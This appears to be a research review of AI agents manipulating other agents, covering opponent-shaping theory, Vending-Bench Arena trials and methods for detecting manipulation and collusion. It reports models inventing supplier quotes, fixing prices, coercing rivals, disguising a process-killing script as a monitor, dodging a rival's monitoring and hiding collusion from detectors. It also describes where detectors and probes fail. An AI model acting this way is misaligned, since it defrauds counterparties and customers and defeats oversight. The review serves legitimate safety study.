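Other agents can sometimes work around a manipulator that refuses to cooperate, if the group has members to spare. With one of four robots doing nothing, the group still succeeded when the lever took two robots to operate, but failed when it took three. Two-player games don't allow for this kind of response.

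Reciprocity offered less protection against a manipulator that tried to disrupt the group. Agents designed to return good treatment succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time among themselves. With the manipulator present, their success rate fell below 30 per cent when the task needed only two robots, and close to zero when it needed three. Li and colleagues suggest limiting the size of incentives, checking them for plausibility and keeping records that a central auditor can inspect. They also suggest that agents should keep exploring regardless of the incentives others offer. This might have helped ShapeLLM's target discover that it could gain by defecting.

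### What a target can guarantee

Learning theory offers guarantees against all shapers, while experiments can test only particular ones. Theorists call Lin and Chen's stricter standard no swap regret. A learner meets it if it could not have done noticeably better by consistently replacing one of its actions with another. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) proves that, in finite games where the payoffs are known, the opponent of such a learner can in the long run earn no more than the opponent would by committing to the best fixed strategy. But the learner may take a very long time to reach this protection.

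This guarantee prevents sustained cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Regret compares a learner's actions with alternatives while holding the other player's moves fixed. By that measure, defecting always scores 1 point more than cooperating in Garcia Segura and colleagues' game, so a learner that meets the standard must defect almost all the time. An opponent can then earn no more than about 1 point per round against it, but the learner also misses the 3 points of mutual cooperation. To be both safe from exploitation and able to cooperate, a target has to consider how its partner will react, which this kind of regret leaves out.

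Keeping its payoffs secret can also help a target. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) proves that no single method can steer every no-regret learner to the manipulator's best outcome if the manipulator doesn't know the learner's payoffs. This holds even if the manipulator has narrowed the payoffs down to two possibilities. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular learner is safe, and DUOS exploited its naive learner without seeing that learner's payoffs.

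Several targets are harder to protect from manipulation than one. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) considers an online marketplace where the owner sets the rules and many sellers use learning algorithms to set prices. The owner can see far more data than any seller. Even if every seller's algorithm has no swap regret, the owner may gain by manipulating them as a group.

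Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that protect the sellers jointly, but every seller must follow the same coordinated scheme. Competing sellers may be unable to coordinate so closely, since they may not trust each other and competition rules often restrict what they can share. The algorithms must also compute a Nash equilibrium in every round, which is believed to be impractical in large games, and the researchers prove that no general solution can avoid this difficulty.

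### Three agents with conflicting instructions

Most of these studies limit agents to a narrow set of choices. Anthropic gave its models much more freedom in the experiment described earlier, where three copies of a model each had to convert the same program into a different language, so at most one could fully succeed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and counted a truce only when all the agents agreed on a resolution. Mythos 5's agents reached a truce in nearly all of their episodes, but two older models did so much less often. In these truces, the agents recognised that the others were following different orders rather than simply being hostile. Many apologised, undid the damage and asked a person to decide.

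This supports the idea that conflict between capable agents need not last. It is weaker evidence about the effect of mutual pressure, because some Mythos agents made peace only after they had shut the others out and were no longer under much pressure. Their restraint may have come from their training or from what they thought their users would want. The three agents were also copies of one model with similar powers, so the experiment doesn't show how Mythos 5 would treat a weaker model or respond to an opponent that never agreed to a truce.

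Most of the early conflict involved force, which limits what another agent can do rather than changing what it chooses. A few Mythos 5 episodes are more relevant to influence. The agents agreed to settle the matter with a performance contest, and the agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour its own version. The others let the Rust agent help write the rules, then accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. A truce can end open conflict and still leave one side with an unfair advantage.

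Copies of a model don't always restrain each other either. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

### Testing one advantage at a time

The existing experiments give a shaper several advantages at once. ShapeLLM's shaper had a longer memory, a longer planning horizon and training settings tuned for each game. A better test would take ShapeLLM's shaper and target after the shaper has learned to exploit the target, then freeze the shaper while the target keeps learning. If the target recovers, the exploitation depended on the shaper continuing to adapt, as it did with DUOS.

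Researchers could then let both agents learn again and give the target one of the shaper's advantages at a time. Each agent should receive only its own payoff, since a shared reward would build in some of the cooperation the test is meant to detect. Researchers could use the target's score to tell which view is right. In Garcia Segura and colleagues' game, a score near 3 would mean mutual pressure had produced cooperation, and a score near 1 would mean it had ended exploitation by destroying cooperation. A score that stayed below 1 would mean the target still could not defend itself.

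The same test should then use models of different sizes, allow free conversation and let agents leave for another partner. It should also set one shaper against several targets, because Collina and colleagues' result implies that a defence may work for each target alone but fail when they face the shaper together.

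## Whether agents turn to manipulation without being told to

Garcia Segura and colleagues deliberately trained a shaper by rewarding it for steering its partner. A company that deploys an agent to buy stock or set prices isn't trying to produce a shaper, but its agent might start manipulating others anyway.

Smith and colleagues told their influencers to manipulate, but an agent could also do so without instruction, because of its goal or because of the agents around it. An ordinary goal, such as making money, may be easier to reach by lying or applying pressure, and an agent may copy misconduct it sees in others.

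### A simulated vending-machine business

The most detailed evidence about goals comes from Vending-Bench, which the company Andon Labs built to test whether a model can make sensible decisions over a long period. In the current version, Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, bargains with them, sets prices and answers customer complaints. The score is the bank balance at the end. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to TechFeed.

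In Vending-Bench Arena, several models each run a vending machine at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods and send money. In a round played in July 2026, the agents knew their rivals were AI agents but not which models they were, because each used a human name. Customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option (Andon Labs, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, 2026), so a small price cut can take most of a rival's sales.

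In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026), the company's co-founder, stresses that nobody asks the models to collude or commit fraud. The models get general tools such as email and internet search, in an environment where misconduct can be profitable, as it can in real life.

However, the instructions tell the model to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance. In a test of an early version of Mythos Preview, they added that only the most profitable agents would keep operating after the year and that the rest faced shutdown, according to *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's account of the test. A human manager might well take these orders as permission to break rules. Vending-Bench therefore tests how models behave under strong pressure to make money, and they may behave differently under more ordinary instructions.

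### Invented quotes and price floors

Andon Labs first noticed serious misconduct in Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. While bargaining, it told a supplier that other distributors were offering chips for 50 to 80 cents. Inc. reports that, according to Andon Labs, the model had invented these quotes. Claude World reports that Opus 4.6 also got 40 per cent off by promising a supplier that it would buy only from them, while buying from others. AI models played the suppliers, so in both cases one agent deceived another for gain.

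In the Arena, Opus 4.6 recruited all three rivals into a price-fixing cartel. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers, according to Futurism. The early version of Mythos Preview went further by making a competitor dependent on it for stock, then threatening to cut off supplies unless it could dictate the competitor's prices. Smith and colleagues would classify this as coercion.

Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, behaved better. Andon Labs found no deception and none of the power-seeking it had seen in earlier models. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often. In one run it accepted a rival's proposal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent. It also often threatened a price war against agents that strayed from the agreed prices, and warned one rival that the rival would run out of money first. Andon Labs lists these threats under price-fixing,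 but they are also coercion.

The deception returned in Claude Fable 5 the following month. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model invented a lower quote to bargain with a supplier and planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did.

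Five runs is a small sample, so Andon Labs also compared the two Claude models in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude. But even after Andon Labs adjusted for the number of emails, Fable 5's rate of emails about coordination was more than double Opus 4.8's.

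The July 2026 round matched Claude Opus 5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. Sol proposed that nobody sell them for less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 when the others agreed, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026).

Suppose customers buy 90 bottles a day. If all three sellers charge $2.15, each sells 30 bottles and makes a profit of $19.50. If one charges $2.14 and takes every sale, it makes $57.60 and the others make nothing. The agreement created a new prisoner's dilemma among the sellers, in which Sol defected. If Sol never meant to keep to the price floor, its proposal was also a deception, and it worked because the other sellers expected to gain by colluding.

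TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with 2 for Sol and 1 for Kimi K3. These counts don't show which model was least likely to keep its agreements, because a model that makes more agreements has more to break. Opus 5 also invented competitors' quotes when bargaining with suppliers. It recognised at one point that price fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed price floors and dividing products between sellers.

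| Model | Invented quotes when bargaining | Price agreements with rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | Recruited all three rivals |
| GPT-5.5 | No | Joined some in an earlier test, none in five later runs |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None found | Accepted proposals and threatened agents that broke them |
| Claude Fable 5 | Yes | Made every proposal in five runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not reported | Proposed a floor, then undercut it; 2 broken truces |
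| Claude Opus 5 | Yes | Proposed and joined agreements; 11 broken truces |

The models faced different rivals in different rounds, so the table is only a rough comparison. A model that never proposed a cartel may have had rivals that proposed one first.

Sol won the July round with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Opus 5 also averaged $11,182 over five runs of Vending-Bench 2, but it had no competitors at its location, so that average can't be used to judge whether colluding with rivals or betraying them was profitable.

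### GPT-5.5 and honest profit

GPT-5.5's behavior is the best evidence that the goal alone does not produce manipulation. In an Arena test, it made more money than Opus 4.7 while telling suppliers only about price quotes it had really received. Opus 4.7 invented quotes, as Opus 4.6 had. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items, and GPT-5.5 paid all of them while Opus 4.7 paid none. GPT-5.5's only misconduct in that test was taking part in price cartels, which it later refused to do in the five runs with Fable 5.

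GPT-5.5 also finished ahead of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in the Arena. It had the same incentives and was good enough at business to beat them, so its honesty can't be explained by a failure to notice opportunities for misconduct. Fable 5 came last in its round despite its schemes, which suggests that much of the misconduct did not help the business.

GPT-5.5 may still have profited from other agents' misconduct. If two sellers agree to keep their prices high, a third that stays out can charge slightly less and take most of their customers. GPT-5.5's success therefore doesn't show that an honest agent would do as well in a market of honest agents, or against more capable manipulators.

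OpenAI's successor to GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, proposed the $2.15 floor and undercut it, so a customer that trusted the new model because of GPT-5.5's good record would have been wrong.

### Training to resist hostile agents

Claude models behaved very differently from GPT-5.5 in the same contest. Anderson reports that Anthropic attributed the Claude models' misconduct to training in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, and left this part of the training out of Opus 4.8.

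Some of the later results fit the explanation well. Opus 4.8 stopped inventing quotes, but it also negotiated worse and was easier to defraud. It accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 had negotiated, and it sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 in one run for an overpriced "membership". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports a similar trade-off in the company's own tests. The model's honesty as an agent improved markedly, but it was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

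All this fits the dual-use view of influence. But on its highest setting, Opus 4.8 also reasoned at much greater length than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs suspects that this filled its memory sooner, forcing it to compress its notes more often and forget more. On a lower setting it did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. So some of its business failures may have been unrelated to the missing training.

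The explanation also doesn't account for some of the misconduct. Anderson writes that the bad behaviour disappeared in Opus 4.8. The lying did, but the model still fixed prices. GPT-5.6 Sol, which Anthropic didn't train, also broke a price agreement it had proposed.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 calls it the company's most aligned model to date on an automated audit of behaviour, and reports that its largest gains in agentic safety were in resisting prompt injection. But in the Arena, Opus 5 went back to inventing quotes. Robustness and deception both fell in Opus 4.8 and both rose in Opus 5. This would make sense if Anthropic had restored some of the old training, but the pattern alone can't establish that it did, and two model changes are weak evidence of a trend.

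A company also can't assume that an agent that does well in a general audit will behave as well when it has rivals. The audit and the Arena measure different things, and an agent that is honest with the person it works for may still lie to a supplier on that person's behalf.

### The simulation objection

The models often know that they are in a simulation, where lying to a supplier hurts nobody, so their behavior may not show how they would treat a real business partner. Before joining one cartel, Opus 4.8 reasoned that the simulation allowed agents to coordinate prices by message. Fable 5 considered withholding money it owed a customer because the customer was part of the simulation. Petersson accepts that this is a big caveat, and says Anthropic has found that models behave differently when they are more aware of being in a simulation.

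The comparison with a board game is imperfect because players of a bluffing game have agreed to be bluffed, whereas the Vending-Bench instructions never say that lying is part of the game. In the same simulation, GPT-5.5 mostly behaved well, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, turned down collusion on the grounds that integrity mattered more than short-term gain. This suggests that a model's values affect what it does in a simulation, but the published results don't rule out that the better-behaved models were slower to recognise that they were in one.

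Fable 5's reasoning also makes it hard to believe that it was only playing. It called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", and later in the same run considered proposing it under the label of "market stabilization". It refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. If it had treated everything in the simulation as harmless, it would have had no reason to refuse. Andon Labs speculates that what the model is willing to do depends on how easily someone could detect it, since quiet collusion is harder to spot than outright fraud.

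Awareness of being in a simulation can also improve an agent's behaviour. Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude in case the simulation's rules penalised it. Andon Labs found that this model's refusals to act unethically seemed to be based more on the possible consequences than on ethical objections. An agent like that could behave worse in a real market with weak enforcement than in a test where it expects to be monitored.

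Some evidence comes from settings closer to ordinary work. Anthropic based its experiment with three agents and one program on behaviour it had seen in real use. The agents had incompatible instructions but no profit to maximise, and nobody told them to deceive. In one run, Opus 4.6 planned to make its version of the program identify itself as a rival's, so that the rival's monitoring software would leave it alone. Opus 4.8 disguised a script that killed competing processes as a system health monitor. Andon Labs had found no deception by Opus 4.8 in the vending business, so a model that appears honest in one setting may still deceive in another.

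Anderson reports that Mythos 5 also put pressure on a real person during a security test, trying to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Such conduct seems rare in everyday use. When Anthropic monitored how its own staff used Opus 5, fewer than 0.01 per cent of the responses it checked included attempts to get round safety filters or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately. But most office work gives an agent no rival to outmanoeuvre, so this low rate is weak evidence of how agents behave when they compete for money.

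The simulation objection is therefore a strong reason not to treat the Arena's numbers as rates of misconduct in real businesses, but it casts much less doubt on the finding that some models will deceive without being told to when they can profit from it.

### Collusion without a conversation

In a simpler experiment by Anthropic, the agents' only business decision is what price to set. Three to eight agents sell the same product and pay the same wholesale price, and each tries to maximise its own profit. Economists call this Bertrand competition. If the game is played only once, each seller wants to undercut the others, and the price falls almost to cost.

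Suppose the wholesale price is 10 and 120 customers buy from the cheapest seller. If three sellers all charge 16, each gets 40 customers and makes a profit of 240. A seller who drops to 15 takes all 120 customers and makes 600, a gain of 360. But if the others respond by cutting their prices to cost, the seller who undercut them misses out on 240 in every later round and is worse off overall after two of those rounds. With eight sellers, each would make only 90 at the agreed price, so a seller who undercut the others would stay ahead for five rounds. Collusion should therefore be harder to keep up in larger groups.

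When Anthropic gave the agents a private channel, they began to collude almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on price floors. In the first round, one agent pointed out that they all paid 10 and that a price war would only reduce "everyone's margin". Nobody had suggested this argument to the agents. It is standard in economics and presumably appears many times in a language model's training data, so the model didn't have to discover collusion by trial and error, as a Q-learner would.

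When the agents had no direct communication, they could still see each other's prices on a public listings board, and they matched them to the penny. Anthropic describes this as collusion too, but it is weaker evidence than the explicit price floors, because competing sellers also match each other's prices as they lower them. To tell collusion from competition, one would have to know how far above 10 the prices settled, which Anthropic doesn't report.

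The agents might not have been influencing each other. Copies of one model tend to make the same choices. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a branch of their code the same name. Several copies that each work out a sensible price from the same information could likewise arrive at the same figure. Customers would pay too much either way, but a ban on messages between sellers' agents wouldn't help if the agents had set their prices independently. Researchers could check by secretly replacing one seller with a program that changes its price at random times. If the other sellers raised their prices when it did, as well as lowering them, they would be responding to each other.

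### Misconduct that spreads by example

An agent with no strong reason of its own to misbehave may still do so after others have. This needn't involve manipulation, since the first agent to misbehave may have no interest in being copied.

Shen and colleagues, cited by Anderson, found that organisations of AI agents often behaved more unethically than the same model did on its own. This suggests that developers can't reliably predict how an agent will behave in a group by testing it alone, though it doesn't show that the agents were copying each other.

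Anderson reports that Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied how misaligned ideas and behaviour spread between agents, and found the risks easy to mitigate for now. Anderson adds that this may be partly because it is hard to simulate the ideas that would really arise and spread among agents.

OpenAI's agents provided an example outside any planned experiment when they attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. One agent justified continuing on the grounds that its peers were doing it. Anderson cautions that the agents probably found their shared message board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so their peers' example may have been more an excuse than a cause.

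It is an open question whether lying to other agents or threatening them would spread as easily as cheating on a task. Lying may spread less easily, because copying a cheat takes little effort, whereas an agent that copies a liar must also find someone to deceive and a lie that works. But an agent that has just lost money because another agent broke a price agreement has both an example to copy and a motive to copy it.

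### What would settle the point

The cheapest useful experiment would rerun the Arena with three sets of instructions. One group of agents would get the current instruction to do whatever it takes, another would be told to run a profitable business, and a third to do so within the law. If invented quotes and cartels largely disappeared in the second group, the cause would be the wording, and developers could fix much of the problem by writing better instructions. If they persisted even in the third, the cause would lie in the models. Each version would need more runs than Andon Labs has usually had. With 24 runs per model instead of 12, a difference in proportions as large as the one between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time.

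Only a company with access to the training process can test Anthropic's explanation properly. It would train four versions of one model: one with business training, one with training against hostile agents, one with both and one with neither. Each version would then deal with both honest and dishonest suppliers, so that researchers could measure how often it lies and how often it believes lies. If the dual-use view is right, any training that makes the model believe fewer lies will also make it lie more. A version that resisted scams without inventing quotes would be a serious counterexample.

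Petersson proposes dealing with the simulation objection by copying a real business at a chosen moment. Andon Labs has AI agents running a shop in San Francisco, a café in Stockholm and several radio stations. The copied agent keeps its full history of real work, but everything after the copy is simulated, so researchers can repeat the same decision many times without harming anyone. Petersson reports that this greatly reduces signs that the agent suspects a simulation, especially in the first few turns.

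Andon Labs has tried the method on a real request to one of its radio agents to play a song associated with Nazi marches. In 25 trials per model, Grok 4.3 played it more than 90 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 refused every time. Researchers could do the same with a negotiation by copying the shop's agent just before it bargains with a supplier's agent and counting how often it invents a rival quote. The test should be short, because a longer simulation gives the agent more chances to notice that it is in one.

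To test whether deception spreads by example, researchers could repeat that negotiation after the agent has watched a colleague win a discount with a made-up price quote. Agents in a control group should see the colleague win the same discount honestly, because learning that hard bargaining works might also make an agent more willing to lie.

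## How influence-seeking can be detected

Researchers can easily count the quotes an agent invents when they wrote the scenario and know which quotes exist. In a live market nobody has a full list of the real quotes, and an agent can also steer others without saying anything false. Researchers have looked for influence-seeking in an agent's incentives, effect on others, messages and internal states.

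### Incentives before training

A developer can look for a motive to influence others before training an agent. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) sets out a formal framework that includes the causal influence diagrams Carroll and colleagues discuss. In this framework, an agent has an instrumental control incentive over a feature of the world if controlling it is a means to more reward.

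Suppose car A is about to cross a bridge, and car B can take either the bridge or a tunnel. A earns 10 points if B takes the tunnel and 4 if both cars crowd onto the bridge. A can tell B that the bridge is about to close, or say nothing. The diagram has one path:

$$\text{A's message} \;\rightarrow\; \text{B's choice of road} \;\rightarrow\; \text{A's reward}$$

If B takes the tunnel 90 per cent of the time after a warning and 50 per cent of the time otherwise, A gets an average of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 points by giving a warning and 7 by staying silent.

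Everitt and colleagues define the incentive with a counterfactual. Let *U* be A's reward and *X* be B's choice, and let $X_d$ be the choice B would make if A sent message *d*. A has the incentive if, for every optimal policy, some message *d* gives

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U],$$

where $U_{X_d}$ is the reward A would get if B's choice changed to $X_d$ and nothing else changed. A's best policy is to send the warning, for 9.4 points. If B instead chose as it does after silence, A would get 7, so the incentive exists. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows this incentive exactly when it contains a path like the one above, so a developer can find it without knowing any of the numbers.

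The diagram also suggests a remedy. Everitt and colleagues describe a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks, which gives it an incentive to change users' opinions. They propose rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from users' original preferences. Car A could likewise be rewarded based on what B would probably have done without hearing from A. A then expects 7 points whatever it says, so it gains nothing by lying. But it also gains nothing by passing on a true warning, and A's owner would have to accept a reward that ignores whether the bridge is clear.

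*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) applies the same diagrams to "delicate" parts of the environment, which an agent should not try to control. But nearly every self-interested agent has an incentive to control such parts when other agents are present, and the diagram for car A is the same whether or not the bridge is really closing. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is, that the developer must already know what causes what, and that diagrams are poor at expressing causal relationships that change over time. The last limitation is serious for opponent shaping, which works by changing how the target responds.

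### Signalling and listening

Once agents are running, researchers can measure influence directly. Jaques and colleagues used two measures besides their influence reward. Speaker consistency is the mutual information between an agent's message *m* and its own next action *a*:

$$SC = \sum_{a,\,m} p(a,m)\,\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}.$$

Instantaneous coordination uses the same formula with another agent's next action in place of the sender's.

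*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) showed that agents can score well on speaker consistency even when their messages don't affect the receiver. The paper distinguished positive signalling, where messages are related to what the sender sees or does, from positive listening, where messages change what the receiver does. Its agents exchanged messages, without penalty, before playing small games whose payoffs changed every round. In games with two actions per agent, speaker consistency was 0.202. It was still 0.198 when Lowe and colleagues replaced every message with a random one before it arrived, so that no information could get through.

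This happened because the same layers produced an agent's actions and its messages, so a layer that had learned to sort situations by the best action also sorted the messages. With separate networks, speaker consistency fell to 0.028. Jaques and colleagues' agents also had one network with two outputs, so some of their senders' consistency may have come from this design. The design probably doesn't explain all of it, because their comparison group had the same design and was less consistent. Speaker consistency is still in use, and *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of the field, lists it under signalling.

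Instantaneous coordination measures listening, but it can fail to detect it. Suppose a sender always truthfully announces which of two actions it will take, and the listener does best by matching that action in half the games and taking the other action in the rest. The listener depends on every message, yet each message precedes each reply equally often across all the games, so the score is zero. Lowe and colleagues therefore recommend changing the message within a single situation and recording how the listener's action probabilities change, which is close to the comparison in the influence reward. In their two-action games, changing the message had almost no effect in 89 per cent of cases.

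A high score on this last test is good evidence of influence, but it does not show whether the influence is manipulative, because a target that follows reversed messages can score as high as one that follows true ones. Researchers should therefore report the score with the change in the target's own return. If a target reacts strongly to messages and earns less than it would without them, the case should be investigated. If it earns more, the influence may still be exploitative, depending on the baseline.

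Switching off the channel can give a misleading measure of that change. Neural networks often fail on unfamiliar input, so a listener might do badly when the messages stop, even if they never contained anything useful. It would be better to replace the messages with ones the sender might have sent in other situations, and to let the listener adapt before measuring its return.

Some behavioural measures require no access to the agents' networks. In the token game that Zaman and colleagues used, one such measure is the gap between what a player promises and what it contributes. In a sample game they published, the manipulator fell short of its promises by an average of 7.5 tokens per round, the player with the next-largest gap by 2.1, and the others by almost nothing. The recorded detection rate was zero, although another player had inspected the manipulator in the first round. A program that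 tallied these gaps would have singled out the manipulator. But a tally works only where promises are explicit and contributions are visible, and it would miss an agent that steers others with true statements, because that agent breaks no promises.

### Comparing runs with and without a motive

Another approach is to run the same scenario many times, giving one agent a motive to influence another in only half of the runs. If the target's decisions differ between the two halves, the cause is the motive or something that came with it. Smith and colleagues used this method to find that one automated researcher was redirecting another. This would have been hard to detect from the first researcher's posts, because they were rarely false.

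They used the same design in three settings where a target checks proposals against written rules: a plan for handling personal data, code with a security flaw, and a draft research report. Every proposal gave the target grounds to reject it. Telling the influencer to deceive raised approvals by 31 percentage points, telling it to persuade raised them by 19, and telling it to coerce raised them by 6.

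A baseline run ended at the target's first decision, while an influencer with instructions could continue after a rejection and send up to four messages. Suppose a target approves a bad proposal 10 per cent of the time whenever it considers one. Four independent chances would raise the approval rate to 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent, even if the influencer had no skill at persuasion. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates include the effect of these extra chances. A baseline agent that resubmitted its proposal just as often, without trying to influence the target, would remove this effect from the comparison.

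It is also hard to tell which kind of influence caused an effect. The instructions to persuade prohibited fabrication, but 57 per cent of those transcripts contained a false claim, compared with 3.5 per cent at baseline. Keeping only the runs in which the influencer followed its instructions creates a different bias, because models differ in what they refuse to do. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, refused to coerce in 95 per cent of its runs. Excluding refusals and other departures from the instructions raised the estimated effect of coercion from 6 points to 15, but a method that corrects for this selection gave an estimate of 9.5 points or lower.

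To look for influence-seeking that nobody asked for, researchers would have to vary the agent's reward and not its instructions. In one set of runs the agent's reward would depend on the target's choice, and in the other it wouldn't. This needs copies of both agents and many runs. With 100 runs of each scenario in each condition, Smith and colleagues had a good chance of detecting an effect for any one pair of models only if it was at least about 13 to 25 points. An agent that manipulated in one run out of a hundred would go unnoticed, and even a clear difference between the two sets wouldn't show which individual exchanges were manipulative.

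### Reading transcripts and asking the agents

Exchanges between agents leave transcripts, and the agents can answer questions about them. After each run, Smith and colleagues asked the influencer whether it had said anything it believed to be false. The share of false claims that influencers admitted ranged from 18 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 100 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An admission is useful evidence, but a denial is weak evidence unless one knows how candid that model usually is. A developer who relied on admissions would also detect the most misconduct in the most candid models.

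Targets recognised threats much better than unsupported claims. When a target rejected a proposal after a threat, it named the coercion 80 per cent of the time, and it usually added that the threat had not affected its decision. Approvals are harder to interpret. Smith and colleagues found 71 sentences in approval messages that mentioned the threats or their costs, and none gave them as a reason for approving. The arguments that came with the threats may have persuaded the targets, or may have offered them a respectable way to give in.

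In the code reviews, targets that approved the code repeated the influencers' unsupported claims as fact, such as claims about which traffic a company's servers let in. Approval was almost as common without a false claim (44 per cent) as with one (48 per cent), so a detector that checks statements against the documents would miss much of this influence. Asking the target wouldn't help either, because it believed what it had been told.

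Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, tested how well seven models can tell a valid correction from manipulation. Simulated users, not other agents, challenged the models' answers, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly. If *H* is the share of right challenges to which a model gives way, and *F* is the share of wrong ones, its ability to tell them apart is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

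where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A model that gives way to 90 per cent of right challenges and 80 per cent of wrong ones scores 1.28 − 0.84 = 0.44. A model with rates of 70 and 20 per cent scores 0.52 + 0.84 = 1.36, although it accepts fewer valid corrections.

The two GPT-6 models in the study scored between 1.5 and 1.8. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three Ministral models scored below 0.9, and Llama 3.3 gave in so often that its score meant little. When Basta and colleagues told three of the models to change an answer only on good grounds, only Llama got better at telling right users from wrong ones. The other two changed their answers less often whether the user was right or wrong, which shows that a target that rejects more messages isn't necessarily a better detector.

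They also asked models that had yielded to the user whether the user's message had changed their answer. Most said it had. But when the user was wrong, Ministral 14B denied it in 16 per cent of cases and Ministral 8B in 31 per cent. Human coders agreed only moderately on how to classify these replies, partly because some models misunderstood the question.

Language models can also judge transcripts as outside observers. *PropGuard* (2026) instructs its detector to distinguish an agent that is trying to manipulate others from one that has merely adopted a manipulated position, which matters when deciding which agent to remove. But it also tells the detector to treat "asserting answers without evidence" as a sign of manipulation and discussing several viewpoints as a sign of innocence. The detector could therefore flag a blunt but honest agent and miss a careful manipulator.

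*Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (Pi, Becker and Bettison, 2025) tested a detector for manipulative assistants in a small hackathon study with simulated human users. The detector almost never flagged an honest assistant, but it missed 73 per cent of the manipulative ones. When it was instead asked for a score from 0 to 10, and anything above a low threshold was flagged, it missed only 20 per cent. When the manipulative assistants could plan ahead, their scores fell and the simulated users complied more often, so the more effective manipulation was also harder to detect.

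### Why most alarms can be false

A detector's value depends on how rare manipulation is. Suppose 1 per cent of exchanges are manipulative, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of honest ones. Out of 10,000 exchanges, 100 are manipulative and 9,900 are honest. The detector flags 90 of the first group and 495 of the second, so the share of its alarms that are right is

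$$\frac{90}{90 + 495} = 15\%.$$

Reducing false alarms to 1 per cent raises the share of flagged exchanges that are manipulative to 48 per cent, and reducing them to 0.1 per cent raises it to 90 per cent. Catching every manipulative exchange while leaving false alarms at 5 per cent would raise it only to 17 per cent.

If a second, equally good detector examined the 585 flagged exchanges and its mistakes were unrelated to the first detector's, it would keep 81 of the true alarms and about 25 of the false ones, so 77 per cent of the remaining alarms would be right. But two detectors that read the same transcript will probably make many of the same mistakes. The second would be more useful if it used different evidence, such as the target's losses or the agents' internal states.

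### Reading internal activations

A developer who runs the agents can examine their activations, the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to recognise a property, such as dishonesty, from these numbers. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on committees of four agents. Sometimes two of the four had agreed in private to push through a bad option. The paper then combined the probe scores for all four agents to decide whether any were colluding.

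The probes' results look nearly perfect on the usual measure, AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen colluding group scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). They reached 1.00 on committees like those in training and also did very well on a blackjack game in which one agent hid the card count in casual table talk. Language models that read the transcripts largely failed to notice the hidden count. But on other new tasks, such as sabotaging a code review, the best method caught only 38 per cent of colluding groups at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

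Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found that a probe could succeed on Rose and colleagues' benchmark by recognising the instruction to collude, because every colluder had received one and no honest agent had. They added agents that received the same instruction and refused it. A probe trained by the published method could not distinguish these agents from real colluders, with an AUROC of 0.46.

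They then trained a probe with refusers among the honest examples. It separated the two groups perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the model's input. To find a signal of the decision itself, they gave agents identical prompts and let each choose whether to join in. A probe trained on these choices still had an AUROC of 0.73 after they removed the instruction, so the activations contain some trace of the decision.

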